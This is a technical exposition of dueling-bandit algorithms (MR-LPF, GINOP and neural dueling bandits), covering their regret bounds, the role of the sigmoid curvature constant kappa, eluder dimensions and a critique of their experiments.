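MaxMinLCB's regret bound, $\kappa^2\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$, is larger than the best rate for numerical feedback by a factor of $\kappa^2\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. Kayal and colleagues designed MR-LPF (Multi-Round Learning from Preference-based Feedback) to remove both parts of this factor. The algorithm splits the $T$ comparisons into a few rounds and uses the answers only at the end of each round. A round here contains many comparisons instead of one. Kayal and colleagues took this structure from Batched Pure Exploration, an algorithm for numerical feedback that Li and Scarlett presented in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches* (2021).

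### The algorithm and its schedule

The learner keeps a set $\mathcal{M}_r$ of actions that could still be the best, which at first contains every action. Round $r$ has three steps:

1. Make $N_r$ comparisons, each time choosing the pair in $\mathcal{M}_r$ with the largest uncertainty $\sigma$, given the pairs already chosen in this round.
2. Fit the logistic estimate $h_r$ to the round's answers.
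3. Drop every action that some other action beats with confidence. An action $x$ stays only if $s(h_r(x,x')) + \beta_r\,\sigma_r(x,x') \ge \tfrac12$ for every $x'$ in $\mathcal{M}_r$.

The estimate and the uncertainty come from the dueling kernel, as in MaxMinLCB. In that algorithm's example, restaurants A, B and C have estimated utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0. C's upper bound against A was 0.51, so C could still be the best. If more data shrink all the half-widths by a fifth and leave the estimates unchanged, this bound falls to 0.47 and the learner drops C. B's upper bound against A is then 0.51, so B stays.

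The lengths of the rounds follow the rule $N_1 = \lceil\sqrt{T}\rceil$ and $N_r = \lceil\sqrt{T N_{r-1}}\rceil$, with the last round cut off at $T$. For $T = 10{,}000$ the schedule is:

| Round | Comparisons | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3,163 | 4,263 |
| 4 | 5,625 | 9,888 |
| 5 | 112 | 10,000 |

The number of rounds is at most $\lceil\log_2\log_2 T\rceil + 1$, so a billion comparisons take at most six rounds. Since $\sigma$ does not depend on the answers, the learner can list all of a round's pairs before it asks about any of them. For example, a thousand people could answer the thousand questions of round 2 at the same time.

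Each round ignores the answers from earlier rounds. Those answers determined which actions survived, so reusing them would make the data depend on the noise. The waste is moderate because later rounds collect more answers. At the end of round 3, the learner uses 3,163 of the 4,263 answers it has collected.

### A narrower confidence interval

MaxMinLCB chooses each pair in the light of all earlier answers, and its confidence band has to allow for this with a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. Within a round of MR-LPF the pairs do not depend on the answers. For this case Kayal and colleagues state that, for any fixed pair $z$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

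$$\big|s(h_t(z)) - s(h(z))\big| \le \beta\,\sigma_t(z), \qquad \beta = L\Big(B + \sqrt{\tfrac{\kappa}{2\lambda}\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\Big),$$

where $L \le \tfrac14$ is again the largest slope of the sigmoid. The information gain has disappeared from the width.

The reason is easiest to see for numerical readings, for which Li and Scarlett use a similar interval by Vakili and others. The error of a kernel ridge regression prediction at one point is a weighted sum of the noise terms, plus a bias that the norm bound limits. If the learner fixes the queries in advance, the weights are constants, and the sum is rarely more than a few standard deviations from zero. The weights depend on the noise if the learner chooses queries based on earlier readings, and the proof then has to bound the error in all directions at once.

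The interval covers one pair, but elimination requires it to hold for all pairs in all $R$ rounds. Kayal and colleagues therefore use

$$\beta_r = L\Big(B + \sqrt{\tfrac{\kappa_r}{\lambda}\log\tfrac{2R|\mathcal{X}|}{\delta}}\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of actions and $\kappa_r$ is the curvature constant for round $r$. For 275 restaurants with $B = 2$, $\lambda = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$, $\kappa = 56.6$ and five rounds, this gives 6.5 in the first round. The width in MaxMinLCB's theorem is 20.7 if the information gain is 10.

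The published proof of this interval has a gap. Kayal and colleagues apply an inequality that requires constant weights, but the weights in the logistic estimate's error formula depend on the answers, even when the learner has fixed the pairs in advance. These weights include the sigmoid's average slope between the true function and the estimate, and the estimate is computed from the answers.

One possible repair is to evaluate the slopes at the true function, which makes the weights constant, and to bound the correction separately. A rough calculation that ignores $\kappa$ suggests that the correction is negligible when a round is much longer than $\gamma^3$, where $\gamma$ is the round's information gain. Long rounds meet this condition for the squared exponential kernel, but for the Matérn kernel they do so only if $\nu > d$. All the results below depend on the confidence interval.

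### Confining kappa to the early rounds

Elimination also makes the remaining comparisons more informative. If $x$ and $x'$ both survive round 1, each has an upper bound of at least 0.5 against the other. When the intervals are valid, this implies

$$\big|P(x \succ x') - \tfrac12\big| \le 2\beta_1\,\sigma_1(x,x').$$

Suppose the first round is long enough to bring the right-hand side down to $\tfrac14$ for all surviving pairs. Every remaining win probability is then between 0.25 and 0.75, so no two surviving restaurants differ by more than 1.1 stars. The inverse slope of the sigmoid is at most $16/3$ in this range, and Kayal and colleagues round it up to 6. From round 2 onwards they use $\kappa_r = 6$ in place of $\kappa$, which lowers the confidence width in the example from 6.5 to 2.5. It also lowers the uncertainty, because the regularisation inside $\sigma$ is now $6\lambda$ instead of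 $\kappa\lambda$. (GINOP, a later algorithm, confines $\kappa$ in a single stage.)

### The regret bound

The proof follows an action through one elimination and adds up what it can cost in the next round.

Because the learner always picks the most uncertain pair, and more data never increase uncertainty, no surviving pair at the end of a round is more uncertain than any pair was when the learner chose it. The squared uncertainties of the chosen pairs add up to at most a constant times the information gain. At the end of round $r$, every pair in $\mathcal{M}_r$ therefore satisfies

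$$\sigma_r(x,x') \le C\sqrt{\gamma_T / N_r}.$$

If the intervals are valid, the best action always survives, since its true chance of winning is at least 0.5 against every opponent. Any other survivor $x$ has an upper bound of at least 0.5 against $x^*$, so its true chance of beating $x^*$ is at least $0.5 - 2\beta_r\sigma_r(x,x^*)$. Hence

$$P(x^* \succ x) - \tfrac12 \le 2\beta_r C\sqrt{\gamma_T/N_r}.$$

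Both actions in every comparison of the next round are survivors. With $N_{r+1} \approx \sqrt{T N_r}$ comparisons, that round adds at most

$$\sqrt{T N_r}\cdot 2\beta_r C\sqrt{\gamma_T/N_r} = 2\beta_r C\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$$

to the regret. The length $N_r$ cancels, which is the reason for the schedule. The first round adds at most $\tfrac12\lceil\sqrt{T}\rceil$, and there are only about $\log_2\log_2 T$ rounds, so the total is of order

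$$\sqrt{\gamma_T\,T\,\log|\mathcal{X}|}$$

up to smaller logarithmic factors. The bound grows more slowly than $T$ for every Matérn kernel, including those for which the bounds of POP-BO and MaxMinLCB guarantee nothing.

### Conditions on the bound

#### Round 2

In their final sum, Kayal and colleagues use the width of the last round for all rounds. But the regret in round 2 depends on $\beta_1$ and on the uncertainty after round 1, and each contributes a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, so the bound for round 2 is of order $\kappa\sqrt{\gamma_{\sqrt{T}}\,T}$, leaving out the logarithm of $|\mathcal{X}|$.

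For the Matérn kernel, $\gamma_{\sqrt{T}}$ grows more slowly than $\gamma_T$, so $\kappa$ drops out of the leading term when $T$ is large enough. For the squared exponential kernel, the two differ only by a constant factor, so $\kappa$ remains. Shortening round 2 by a factor of $\kappa$ would remove it. The next few rounds would also be shorter, but later ones would be nearly as long as before, because each round's length depends only on the square root of the previous round's length.

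#### The threshold $T_0$

The theorem holds only for $T \ge T_0$, where $T_0$ is the budget at which the first round is long enough to ensure that all remaining win probabilities lie between 0.25 and 0.75. As Kayal and colleagues say, $T_0$ is independent of $T$, but it depends strongly on $\kappa$. The condition in their appendix requires a first round of order $\kappa^2\gamma\log|\mathcal{X}|$. The first round has length $\sqrt{T}$, so $T_0$ is of order $\kappa^4\gamma^2\log^2|\mathcal{X}|$.

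In the example with 275 restaurants and an information gain of 10, $T_0$ is about ten trillion comparisons, but the regret bound would fall below the trivial limit of $T/2$ after about 550,000. A learner with fewer than $T_0$ comparisons can compute a valid constant from its own intervals. If no win probability between surviving actions can differ from 0.5 by more than $g$, then $\kappa_r = 1/(\tfrac14 - g^2)$ is sufficient.

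That does not help much at $T = 10{,}000$. Suppose the learner spends all 5,625 comparisons of round 4 on two very dissimilar restaurants. With $\beta = 6.5$ and $\kappa = 56.6$, the half-width after the round is still 0.65, so the learner could not drop the worse restaurant even if it lost every comparison. Any practical version has to use a much smaller width than the theorem's.

#### Continuous sets

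For a continuous set, $\log|\mathcal{X}|$ is infinite, so the theorem as stated gives no guarantee. Li and Scarlett describe the usual remedy for the unit cube, which is to replace it with a grid of $T^{d/2}$ points spaced $1/\sqrt{T}$ apart. The utility functions are Lipschitz continuous for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with $\nu > 1$, so the best grid point is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the true maximum. Over $T$ comparisons, this adds only about $\sqrt{T}$ to the regret.

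On this grid, $\log|\mathcal{X}|$ becomes $\tfrac{d}{2}\log T$, so the regret bound grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{d \log T}$, which is harmless in theory. Computation is a bigger problem, because the learner has to search all pairs for the most uncertain one. With $T = 10{,}000$, a two-dimensional grid has 10,000 points and about 50 million pairs, while a 32-dimensional grid has $10^{64}$ points. Li and Scarlett mention an alternative that uses the grid only in the analysis, but it also requires the estimate and its uncertainty to vary smoothly between grid points.

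### How many comparisons a good recommendation takes

After the last full round, the learner can recommend any surviving action. Its simple regret is of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T/T}$, up to logarithmic factors. For the Matérn kernel $\gamma_T$ is about $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, so the simple regret is about

$$\epsilon \approx T^{\frac12\left(\frac{d}{2\nu+d} - 1\right)} = T^{-\nu/(2\nu+d)}.$$

Solving for $T$ gives the sample complexity

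$$T \approx \epsilon^{-(2\nu+d)/\nu} = \epsilon^{-(2 + d/\nu)}.$$

With $\nu = 2.5$ in two dimensions, the exponent is 2.8, so halving the error takes about seven times as many comparisons. In 32 dimensions, the exponent is 14.8, and it takes about 28,500 times as many. For the linear and squared exponential kernels, the exponent is 2, so it takes four times as many, up to logarithmic factors.

The corollary assumes that the last round is complete. In the schedule for $T = 10{,}000$, the last round has only 112 comparisons, too few to support the stated guarantee. The learner should then rely on the elimination at the end of round 4, which weakens the guarantee by only a constant factor.

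### The match with numerical feedback

Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved how many numerical readings any algorithm needs. The proof rests on the same count of separate bumps that gives the best possible regret rate for Matérn kernels. For a bump of height $2\epsilon$, the norm bound permits about $(B/\epsilon)^{d/\nu}$ places. Testing one place against noise of variance $\sigma^2$ takes about $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$ readings, which gives

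$$T \ge c\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac{B}{\epsilon}\Big)^{d/\nu}$$

for some constant $c$. For fixed $B$ and $\sigma$, this has the same exponent, $2 + d/\nu$, as the number of comparisons that MR-LPF needs. For the squared exponential kernel, the lower bound is of order $\epsilon^{-2}\log^{d/2}(1/\epsilon)$, so it agrees with MR-LPF's $\epsilon^{-2}$ but has a smaller power of the logarithm.

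Kayal and colleagues conclude that finding a nearly optimal action takes the same order of samples with comparisons as with numerical readings. They present this match as an informal justification of optimality, not a proof, because the noise differs. Two readings with Gumbel noise yield one Bradley–Terry comparison, so a learner that needs $T$ comparisons needs at most $2T$ such readings. A lower bound on the number of Gumbel-noise readings would therefore also imply one for comparisons, but Scarlett and colleagues proved their lower bound for Gaussian noise.

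A direct argument closes this gap. Suppose two candidate functions assign utility differences of $u$ and $v$ to the same pair. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well an observation separates two hypotheses, is then at most $(u-v)^2/8$ between the two distributions of the person's answer. A reading of the difference with Gaussian noise of variance 4 would have a divergence equal to this bound. The bump-counting argument needs only a bound of this kind for each observation, so it also applies to comparisons, though the constants in the result differ.

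Suppose a person could report the perceived utility difference between two actions as a number, with the logistic noise that the Bradley–Terry model implies, instead of only saying which action they prefer. The preference alone contains three quarters of the Fisher information in that number when the actions are nearly tied, but only 5% when they differ by four stars. Comparisons are therefore nearly as informative as such numbers only after the learner has removed the poor actions.

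Numerical readings remain far better than comparisons if they have much less noise than the person's judgments. *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of feedback on the hydrogen yields of 63 catalysts made from silver, gold and zinc. With the same number of queries, a method that used noisy yields had markedly lower regret than all the methods that used only comparisons. The paper then gave both kinds the same total budget and let a reading cost one, three, five or seven times as much as a comparison. Comparisons became the better choice when they were cheap enough. Orders of growth cannot settle this choice because they leave out the constant factors it depends on.

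### Experiments

Kayal and colleagues compared MR-LPF with MaxMinLCB over 60 runs per task. For three tasks, they built one-dimensional functions that satisfy the norm assumption. They assigned random values to ten points between 0 and 1 and took the kernel ridge regression fit as the true utility, using a squared exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with $\nu = 2.5$ and $\nu = 1.5$. Each of these runs lasted 300 comparisons. The other two tasks were a one-dimensional Ackley function and the Yelp restaurants from the MaxMinLCB benchmark, with 2,000 comparisons each.

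They report that MR-LPF had lower regret than MaxMinLCB on every task. Their plots show the regret at each step instead of a running total. MR-LPF's regret starts high, stays roughly constant within a round and falls sharply at each elimination, so a lower curve late in the run does not necessarily mean lower total regret.

MaxMinLCB and MR-LPF both used a width of $\beta = 1$ on the synthetic functions. On the Yelp data, Kayal and colleagues tried five widths for each algorithm and kept the best, which was 2 for MaxMinLCB and 0.1 for MR-LPF. With their $\lambda$ of 0.05, the theorem's width would be above 70 in the first round and above 9 in the later rounds.

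The uncertainty of a pair is at most $\sqrt{2}$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ each half-width is at most about 0.14. The learner makes its first eliminations after 45 comparisons, which can include at most 90 of the 275 restaurants. It evaluates the rest only by their similarity to those it has shown, and eliminations are permanent.

MR-LPF's small confidence width probably explains much of its good result. MaxInP has a similar selection rule but used the same confidence band as MaxMinLCB, and its regret on the same restaurants was more than twice MaxMinLCB's.

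Lazzaro and colleagues, two of whom also co-authored Kayal and colleagues' paper, later tested MR-LPF against their own method, PF-TS. For each comparison, PF-TS runs Thompson sampling twice, once to choose each action. Its regret bound is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$, leaving out $\kappa$, which is weaker in theory than MR-LPF's.

Over 30 runs of 300 comparisons each on the Ackley function, MR-LPF's total regret was much higher than PF-TS's, while MaxMinLCB's was competitive with PF-TS's. At the end, however, MR-LPF's regret per comparison was competitive. On the catalyst data, with 800 comparisons, PF-TS again had substantially lower total regret than MR-LPF, and it also had the lowest regret at the end.

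The schedule explains part of this. With a budget of 300 comparisons, the first two rounds use 92, and the learner makes only one elimination before they end. Within a round, it also keeps showing an action that has lost every duel so far.

High early regret matters most when every comparison burdens a person, such as someone testing hearing-aid settings, where a poor one is unpleasant to wear. MR-LPF also requires $T$ to be fixed in advance, because all the round lengths depend on it. If $T$ is set to 10,000 comparisons and the person stops after 1,000, the algorithm has eliminated actions only once, using the first 100 answers. MR-LPF is better suited to searches where many people can answer in parallel and only the final recommendation matters.

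## Reward functions beyond kernels (GINOP)

The algorithms so far rely on a known kernel, and their bounds depend on its information gain. In a preprint from September 2026, Ben Yahmed and colleagues present GINOP (Generic INformative OPtimism), an algorithm that needs only a known class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions with values in $[-S, S]$ that contains $f$. The class can be a ball in an RKHS, but it can also be the set of functions given by a formula with unknown parameters or by a neural network of fixed size. A general class has no kernel from which to compute information gain, so the regret proof needs another measure of how long a learner can stay uncertain.

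### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced such a measure, the eluder dimension, in 2013. It is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which, for each query, some two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier queries but differ on this one by more than some threshold $\epsilon$. A learner whose model fits the earlier queries can therefore still be wrong about the next one.

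Suppose a learner can rate restaurants directly and knows that at most one of 275 has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0. As long as every rating has been 0, any untried restaurant could still have utility 1, so the eluder dimension is 275. Yet the class has only 276 functions, which is very few by the standards of supervised learning. In a similar example in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), the eluder dimension equals the number of actions, while the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the usual measure of how many examples supervised learning needs, is 1.

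Linear functions of $d$ coordinates are far easier to explore. After about $d$ sufficiently different queries the learner can predict the rest, and the eluder dimension is of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. The eluder dimension can be much larger for neural networks. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), it is exponential in $d$ even for a single neuron that outputs the positive part of a linear function. The same text shows that a different algorithm can do better on that class, so a class with a large eluder dimension is not necessarily hard to learn, but bounds like GINOP's are useless for it.

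### Weighting errors by the slope

In a dueling bandit, a query is a pair $z = (x, x')$. The utility difference under a candidate function $g$ is $h_g(z) = g(x) - g(x')$, and the true difference is $h_f(z)$. The ordinary eluder dimension measures errors by the square of $h_g(z) - h_f(z)$, but the comparison outcomes only limit errors in win probability. A proof has to multiply by $\kappa$ to convert a bound on probability errors into one on utility errors.

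Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) prove in *Eluder dimension* that, for some linear classes with a sigmoid link, the ordinary dimension must grow exponentially with $S$, as $\kappa$ does. The exponential growth is therefore not just a weakness of the proofs. However, the exponent in their lower bound is only about $S/4300$, and the bound exceeds $d$ only when $S$ and $d$ are both above about 50,000. The result matters in principle but has little bearing on utilities of realistic size.

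Ben Yahmed and colleagues build the slope of the sigmoid into the definition. In their locally sensitive eluder dimension, a new pair $z$ can surprise a learner who has seen $z_1, \dots, z_n$ if some $g$ in the class satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}_i(f, g) \le \epsilon^2 \quad\text{and}\quad s'\big(h_f(z)\big)\,\big(h_g(z) - h_f(z)\big)^2 > \epsilon^2.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_i(f,g)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers that $f$ and $g$ predict for pair $z_i$. The first condition means that one could hardly tell $g$ from $f$ from the past answers. The second means that $g$ is wrong about the new pair by enough to matter. Mistaking a difference of 10 for one of 12 and mistaking a tie for a difference of 2 both have a squared error of 4. With the weights, the first mistake counts as 0.0002 and the second as 1. The dimension depends on the unknown $f$, but it appears only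 in the proof, so the learner never has to compute it.

Bakhtiari and colleagues keep $\kappa$ out of the leading term by a different method, using the eluder dimension only for small errors and counting the rounds with larger errors separately. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that the number of those rounds can grow linearly with $T$, but they are considering a definition that restricts the set of functions. The corrected version of *Eluder dimension* instead restricts the size of the errors and counts only errors on actions the learner chose, so the objection doesn't seem to apply.

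### The confidence set and the choice rule

GINOP's confidence set has the same form as POP-BO's, with $\mathcal{F}$ in place of the norm ball. Its margin is

$$\eta_t = \tfrac52 + 60(2S+1)\log\frac{N\,(e + \log(1+t))}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the covering number of the class at a distance of $1/T$ in log-loss. POP-BO's margin grows as $\sqrt{t}$, while this one hardly changes with $t$.

The uncertainty $\omega_t(x,x')$ of a pair is the largest disagreement between any two functions in the confidence set about the utility difference of $x$ and $x'$. In each round GINOP shows the pair that maximises

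$$\hat{f}_t(x) + \hat{f}_t(x') + \omega_t(x, x'),$$

where $\hat{f}_t$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate. The first two terms favour good actions, and the third favours informative comparisons. Suppose restaurants A, B and C have estimated utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, at an early and a later stage of the search:

| Pair | Sum of estimates | Early $\omega$ | Early score | Later $\omega$ | Later score |
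|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Early on, the learner compares A with C, even though C looks poor, because their difference is the least certain. Later it shows A twice.

The rule never pairs an action with itself while some function in the confidence set ranks another action above it. If a function in the set ranks $x'$ above $x$, then it disagrees with the estimate about the pair by more than $x$'s estimated lead over $x'$, so $\omega_t(x,x') > \hat{f}_t(x) - \hat{f}_t(x')$. Adding $\hat{f}_t(x) + \hat{f}_t(x')$ to both sides shows that $(x,x')$ has a higher score than $(x,x)$. At the start, the set contains functions that disagree about nearly every ranking, so the rule chooses two different actions.

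### From uncertainty to regret

The rule also limits the regret of each round. Let $\rho_t$ be the average shortfall of the two actions shown. If the confidence set contains $f$, the best action's true lead over $x_t$ is at most its estimated lead plus $\omega_t(x^*, x_t)$, and likewise for $x_t'$. The pair $(x^*, x_t')$ did not have the highest score, which gives

$$\hat{f}_t(x^*) - \hat{f}_t(x_t) \le \omega_t(x_t,x_t') - \omega_t(x^*, x_t').$$

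The same argument applied to $(x^*, x_t)$ gives a matching inequality for $x_t'$. Adding the bounds on the two shortfalls cancels the uncertainties that involve $x^*$ and leaves $\rho_t \le \omega_t(x_t, x_t')$. Therefore, if GINOP pairs an action with itself, that action must be the best.

It remains to bound the sum of the uncertainties. Let $D$ be the locally sensitive eluder dimension. Every function in the confidence set has a total divergence from $f$ of at most $4\eta_T$ over the past duels. Suppose the weighted squared error in some round exceeds $\epsilon^2$. Any group of past duels that should have ruled out an error this large must account for more than $\epsilon^2$ of the total divergence, so there can be at most $4\eta_T/\epsilon^2$ such groups without overlap. More than $(4\eta_T/\epsilon^2 + 1)D$ rounds with errors this large would produce too many groups, so there are at most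 that many such rounds. Summing over all values of $\epsilon$ shows that the sum of $\sqrt{s'_t}\,\omega_t$ is of order $\sqrt{T D \log N}$ up to logarithms, where $s'_t$ is the sigmoid's slope at the true difference of the pair shown.

The slope $s'_t$ could be as small as $1/\kappa$, but only in rounds with high regret. Two actions with average shortfall $\rho_t$ differ by at most $2\rho_t$. The slope is $\tfrac14$ at a difference of zero and changes by at most $\tfrac14$ per unit, so

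$$\tfrac14 \le s'_t + \tfrac12 \rho_t.$$

If both restaurants are within half a star of the best, for example, the slope is at least 0.235. Taking square roots and multiplying by $2\omega_t$ gives $\omega_t \le 2\sqrt{s'_t}\,\omega_t + \sqrt{2\rho_t}\,\omega_t$. Summing over rounds and applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the last term leads to

$$R_T \le a + b\sqrt{R_T}, \qquad a = 2\sum_t \sqrt{s'_t}\,\omega_t, \qquad b^2 = 2\sum_t \omega_t^2.$$

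Regret now appears on both sides. Solving the inequality gives $R_T \le 2a + 2b^2$. The sum in $b^2$ has no slopes in it, so bounding it does introduce $\kappa$, but this sum grows only logarithmically with $T$ when $D$ and $\log N$ do. The theorem states that, up to logarithmic factors, regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T\, D \log N} + \kappa\, D^2 \log N.$$

The factor $D^2$ in the second term comes from a general-purpose lemma for adding up the errors. Integrating the count of large errors over all thresholds reduces it to $D$, up to a logarithm.

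### Linear utilities

For linear utilities, $D$ and $\log N$ are both of order $d$ up to logarithms, so GINOP's regret is of order

$$d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3.$$

A lower bound of order $d\sqrt{T}$ by Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) shows that the first term has the best possible growth in $d$ and $T$. With $d = 32$ and utilities in $[-5,5]$, GINOP's bound falls below the trivial limit of $10T$ after 72 million comparisons. Replacing $\kappa d^3$ with $\kappa d^2$ would reduce this to 2.3 million, while a bound of $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ would require about five billion.

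Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons are statistically as efficient as direct observations of reward. This holds for how regret grows at large $T$, because a duel between nearly equal options provides a fixed amount of information, but not for the early search, when $\kappa$ dominates the bound.

They contrast their result with earlier linear algorithms that have $\kappa$ in the leading term, but one earlier algorithm, RCDB-S, had already removed it. RCDB-S was introduced in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) and weights past duels by the local slope. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also remove $\kappa$ for general classes in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, a preprint from the same month as GINOP. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, first picks the action with the highest estimated utility.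 It then picks an opponent that also has a high estimated utility and could plausibly beat the first action by much more than estimated.

The three algorithms' bounds depend differently on the range of utilities. GINOP's theorem does not show this dependence, but its proof multiplies $\log N$ by a factor of about $S$ and $D$ by another factor.

| Algorithm | Leading term | Lower-order term |
|---|---|---|
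| RCDB-S | $S^{1.5} d\sqrt{T}$ | depends on $\kappa$ |
| SI-CDB | $\sqrt{S}\, d\sqrt{T}$ | $\kappa^2 S^2 d^2$ |
| GINOP | $S d\sqrt{T}$ | $\kappa d^3$, times a power of $S$ |

SI-CDB has the smallest leading term, but its lower-order term contains $\kappa^2$, which is about 485 million when $S = 5$.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why the second action matters even to someone who cares only about the first. If the second action is much worse, the answer is nearly certain, however good the first action is. If both actions are close to the best, their utilities are close to each other, so the slope is near $\tfrac14$.

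### Kernels as a special case

For a utility function in an RKHS, Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that

$$D = O\big(\gamma_T(\lambda)\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{2\epsilon(1+S)}{(2S)^2},$$

where $\gamma_T(\lambda)$ is the information gain of the dueling kernel with regularisation $\lambda$. The general measure therefore adds no hidden factor of $\kappa$ when the class comes from a kernel. But the theorem sets $\epsilon = 1/T^2$, so $\lambda$ shrinks as $T$ grows. The usual growth rates for $\gamma_T$ assume a fixed $\lambda$. For the linear and squared exponential kernels the difference is only a constant factor, but for Matérn kernels it is a power of $T$.

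### Experiments

Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran three tests with 30 actions and 2,000 comparisons each, averaged over 20 trials. They report that GINOP had lower regret than every other algorithm except MR-LPF, which did about as well in the kernel test.

The linear test used 10, 15 and 20 dimensions with $S = 2$, and the competitors were MaxInP and two other algorithms with bounds of order $\kappa d \sqrt{T}$. The kernel test used a one-dimensional Ackley function on $[-5,5]$ as the utility, with POP-BO, MaxMinLCB and MR-LPF as competitors. The third test used the utility $\cos(3\theta^\top x)$ in ten dimensions, with two neural-network algorithms as competitors.

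They attribute GINOP's advantage to its better dependence on $\kappa$, but the tests don't isolate this cause. Utilities in $[-2,2]$ give a $\kappa$ of at most 56.6, and the cosine utility gives at most 9.5. A direct test would widen the range of utilities and check whether GINOP's advantage grows, but the linear test varied only the dimension. The algorithms also choose pairs differently, which can affect regret at any $\kappa$. For instance, MaxInP did poorly in the MaxMinLCB experiments even though all the selection rules used the same confidence band.

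The kernel test may have made little use of the kernel. The 30 actions are 0.345 apart, and the Matérn kernel, with $\nu = 2.5$, has a lengthscale of 0.1. Unless the inputs were rescaled, neighbouring actions have a similarity of only 0.013, so an answer about one action gives almost no information about the next. For the cosine test, Ben Yahmed and colleagues do not state which class of functions GINOP fitted. If it was the class of cosines, GINOP was given the form of the reward function, unlike the neural networks.

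The tests also make no meaningful use of the theorem's confidence set. In the ten-dimensional linear test, its margin would be about 36,000, while 2,000 answers can change the log-likelihood by at most 8,000, so the set would never exclude any function. Ben Yahmed and colleagues do not report the width they used instead.

### The cost of searching over pairs

For linear and kernel utilities, an ellipsoid around the confidence set gives $\omega_t$ in closed form, and the learner can score every pair of actions in a finite set. There are 435 pairs for 30 actions and 37,675 for the 275 restaurants. For a general class, each score requires a search for the two functions in the confidence set that disagree most about the pair. This search is not convex with a neural network, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. SI-CDB fixes its first action before it looks for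 an opponent, so it needs 275 searches per round for the restaurants instead of 37,675. Its guarantee still assumes that every search finds the exact optimum.

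## Wide neural networks treated as kernels

GINOP's guarantee covers neural networks in principle, but GINOP must search a non-convex confidence set to make each choice. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) avoids this search by using very wide networks. Training hardly changes the individual weights of such a network, so it behaves like a kernel method, and its uncertainty has a closed form.

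### The neural tangent kernel

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be its random starting weights. Close to the start, a first-order expansion gives

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + g(x)^\top(\theta - \theta_0), \qquad g(x) = \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x).$$

Verma and colleagues initialize the weights so that the first term is zero for every input. The rest is a linear function of $\theta - \theta_0$, with the gradient $g(x)$ as its feature vector. For a network with $m$ units in each hidden layer, let $\phi(x) = g(x)/\sqrt{m}$. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product $k(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$. It depends on the random initial weights but approaches a fixed function as $m$ grows.

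The expansion is accurate only if the weights stay near $\theta_0$. The training loss is therefore the logistic loss on past comparisons plus a penalty on the distance from $\theta_0$. The penalty keeps that distance below $2\sqrt{t/(\lambda m)}$ after $t$ comparisons. With two hidden layers of 10,000 units, $\lambda = 1$ and 100 comparisons, the whole weight vector moves by at most 0.2, spread over more than 100 million weights.

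For one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output the positive part of their input, the wide-network limit has a simple formula. If the inputs have length 1, the kernel depends only on the angle $\alpha$ between them. Scaled to equal 1 at $\alpha = 0$, it is

$$k(\alpha) = \frac{2(\pi - \alpha)\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha}{2\pi}.$$

This gives 0.96 at 10 degrees, 0.80 at 30 degrees and 0.16 at 90 degrees. At small angles the similarity falls in proportion to the angle, much as the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1/2$ does with distance. The tangent kernel therefore allows rough functions, which take many comparisons to learn.

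### The uncertainty of a pair

As in the dueling kernel, the feature vector of a duel is $\phi(x) - \phi(x')$. Write $v_i$ for this vector in past duel $i$, and $v$ for the pair in question. Then

$$\sigma_t^2(x,x') = \lambda\kappa\; v^\top V_t^{-1} v, \qquad V_t = \lambda\kappa I + \sum_{i=1}^t v_i v_i^\top.$$

This is MaxMinLCB's uncertainty formula, with the tangent kernel inside the dueling kernel.

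Suppose restaurants A, B and C have feature vectors at 0, 30 and 90 degrees. Before any duel, the uncertainty is 1.30 for A against C and 0.63 for A against B. With $\lambda\kappa = 1$, one duel between A and C lowers the uncertainty for A against C to 0.79. It also lowers the uncertainty for A against B to 0.55, even though B was not in that duel.

### The two algorithms

In each round the learner receives a context, such as a user, and a finite set of actions. The vector $x$ describes an action together with its context. NDB-UCB then does the following:

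1. Train the network on all past duels.
2. Choose as first action $x_t$ the one with the highest estimated utility $f_{\theta_t}(x)$.
3. Choose as second action $x_t'$ the one that maximises $f_{\theta_t}(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x, x_t)$.

NDB-TS differs only in the third step. For every action, it draws a lead over $x_t$ from a normal distribution whose mean is the estimated lead and whose standard deviation is $\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x,x_t)$. It then picks the action with the largest draw.

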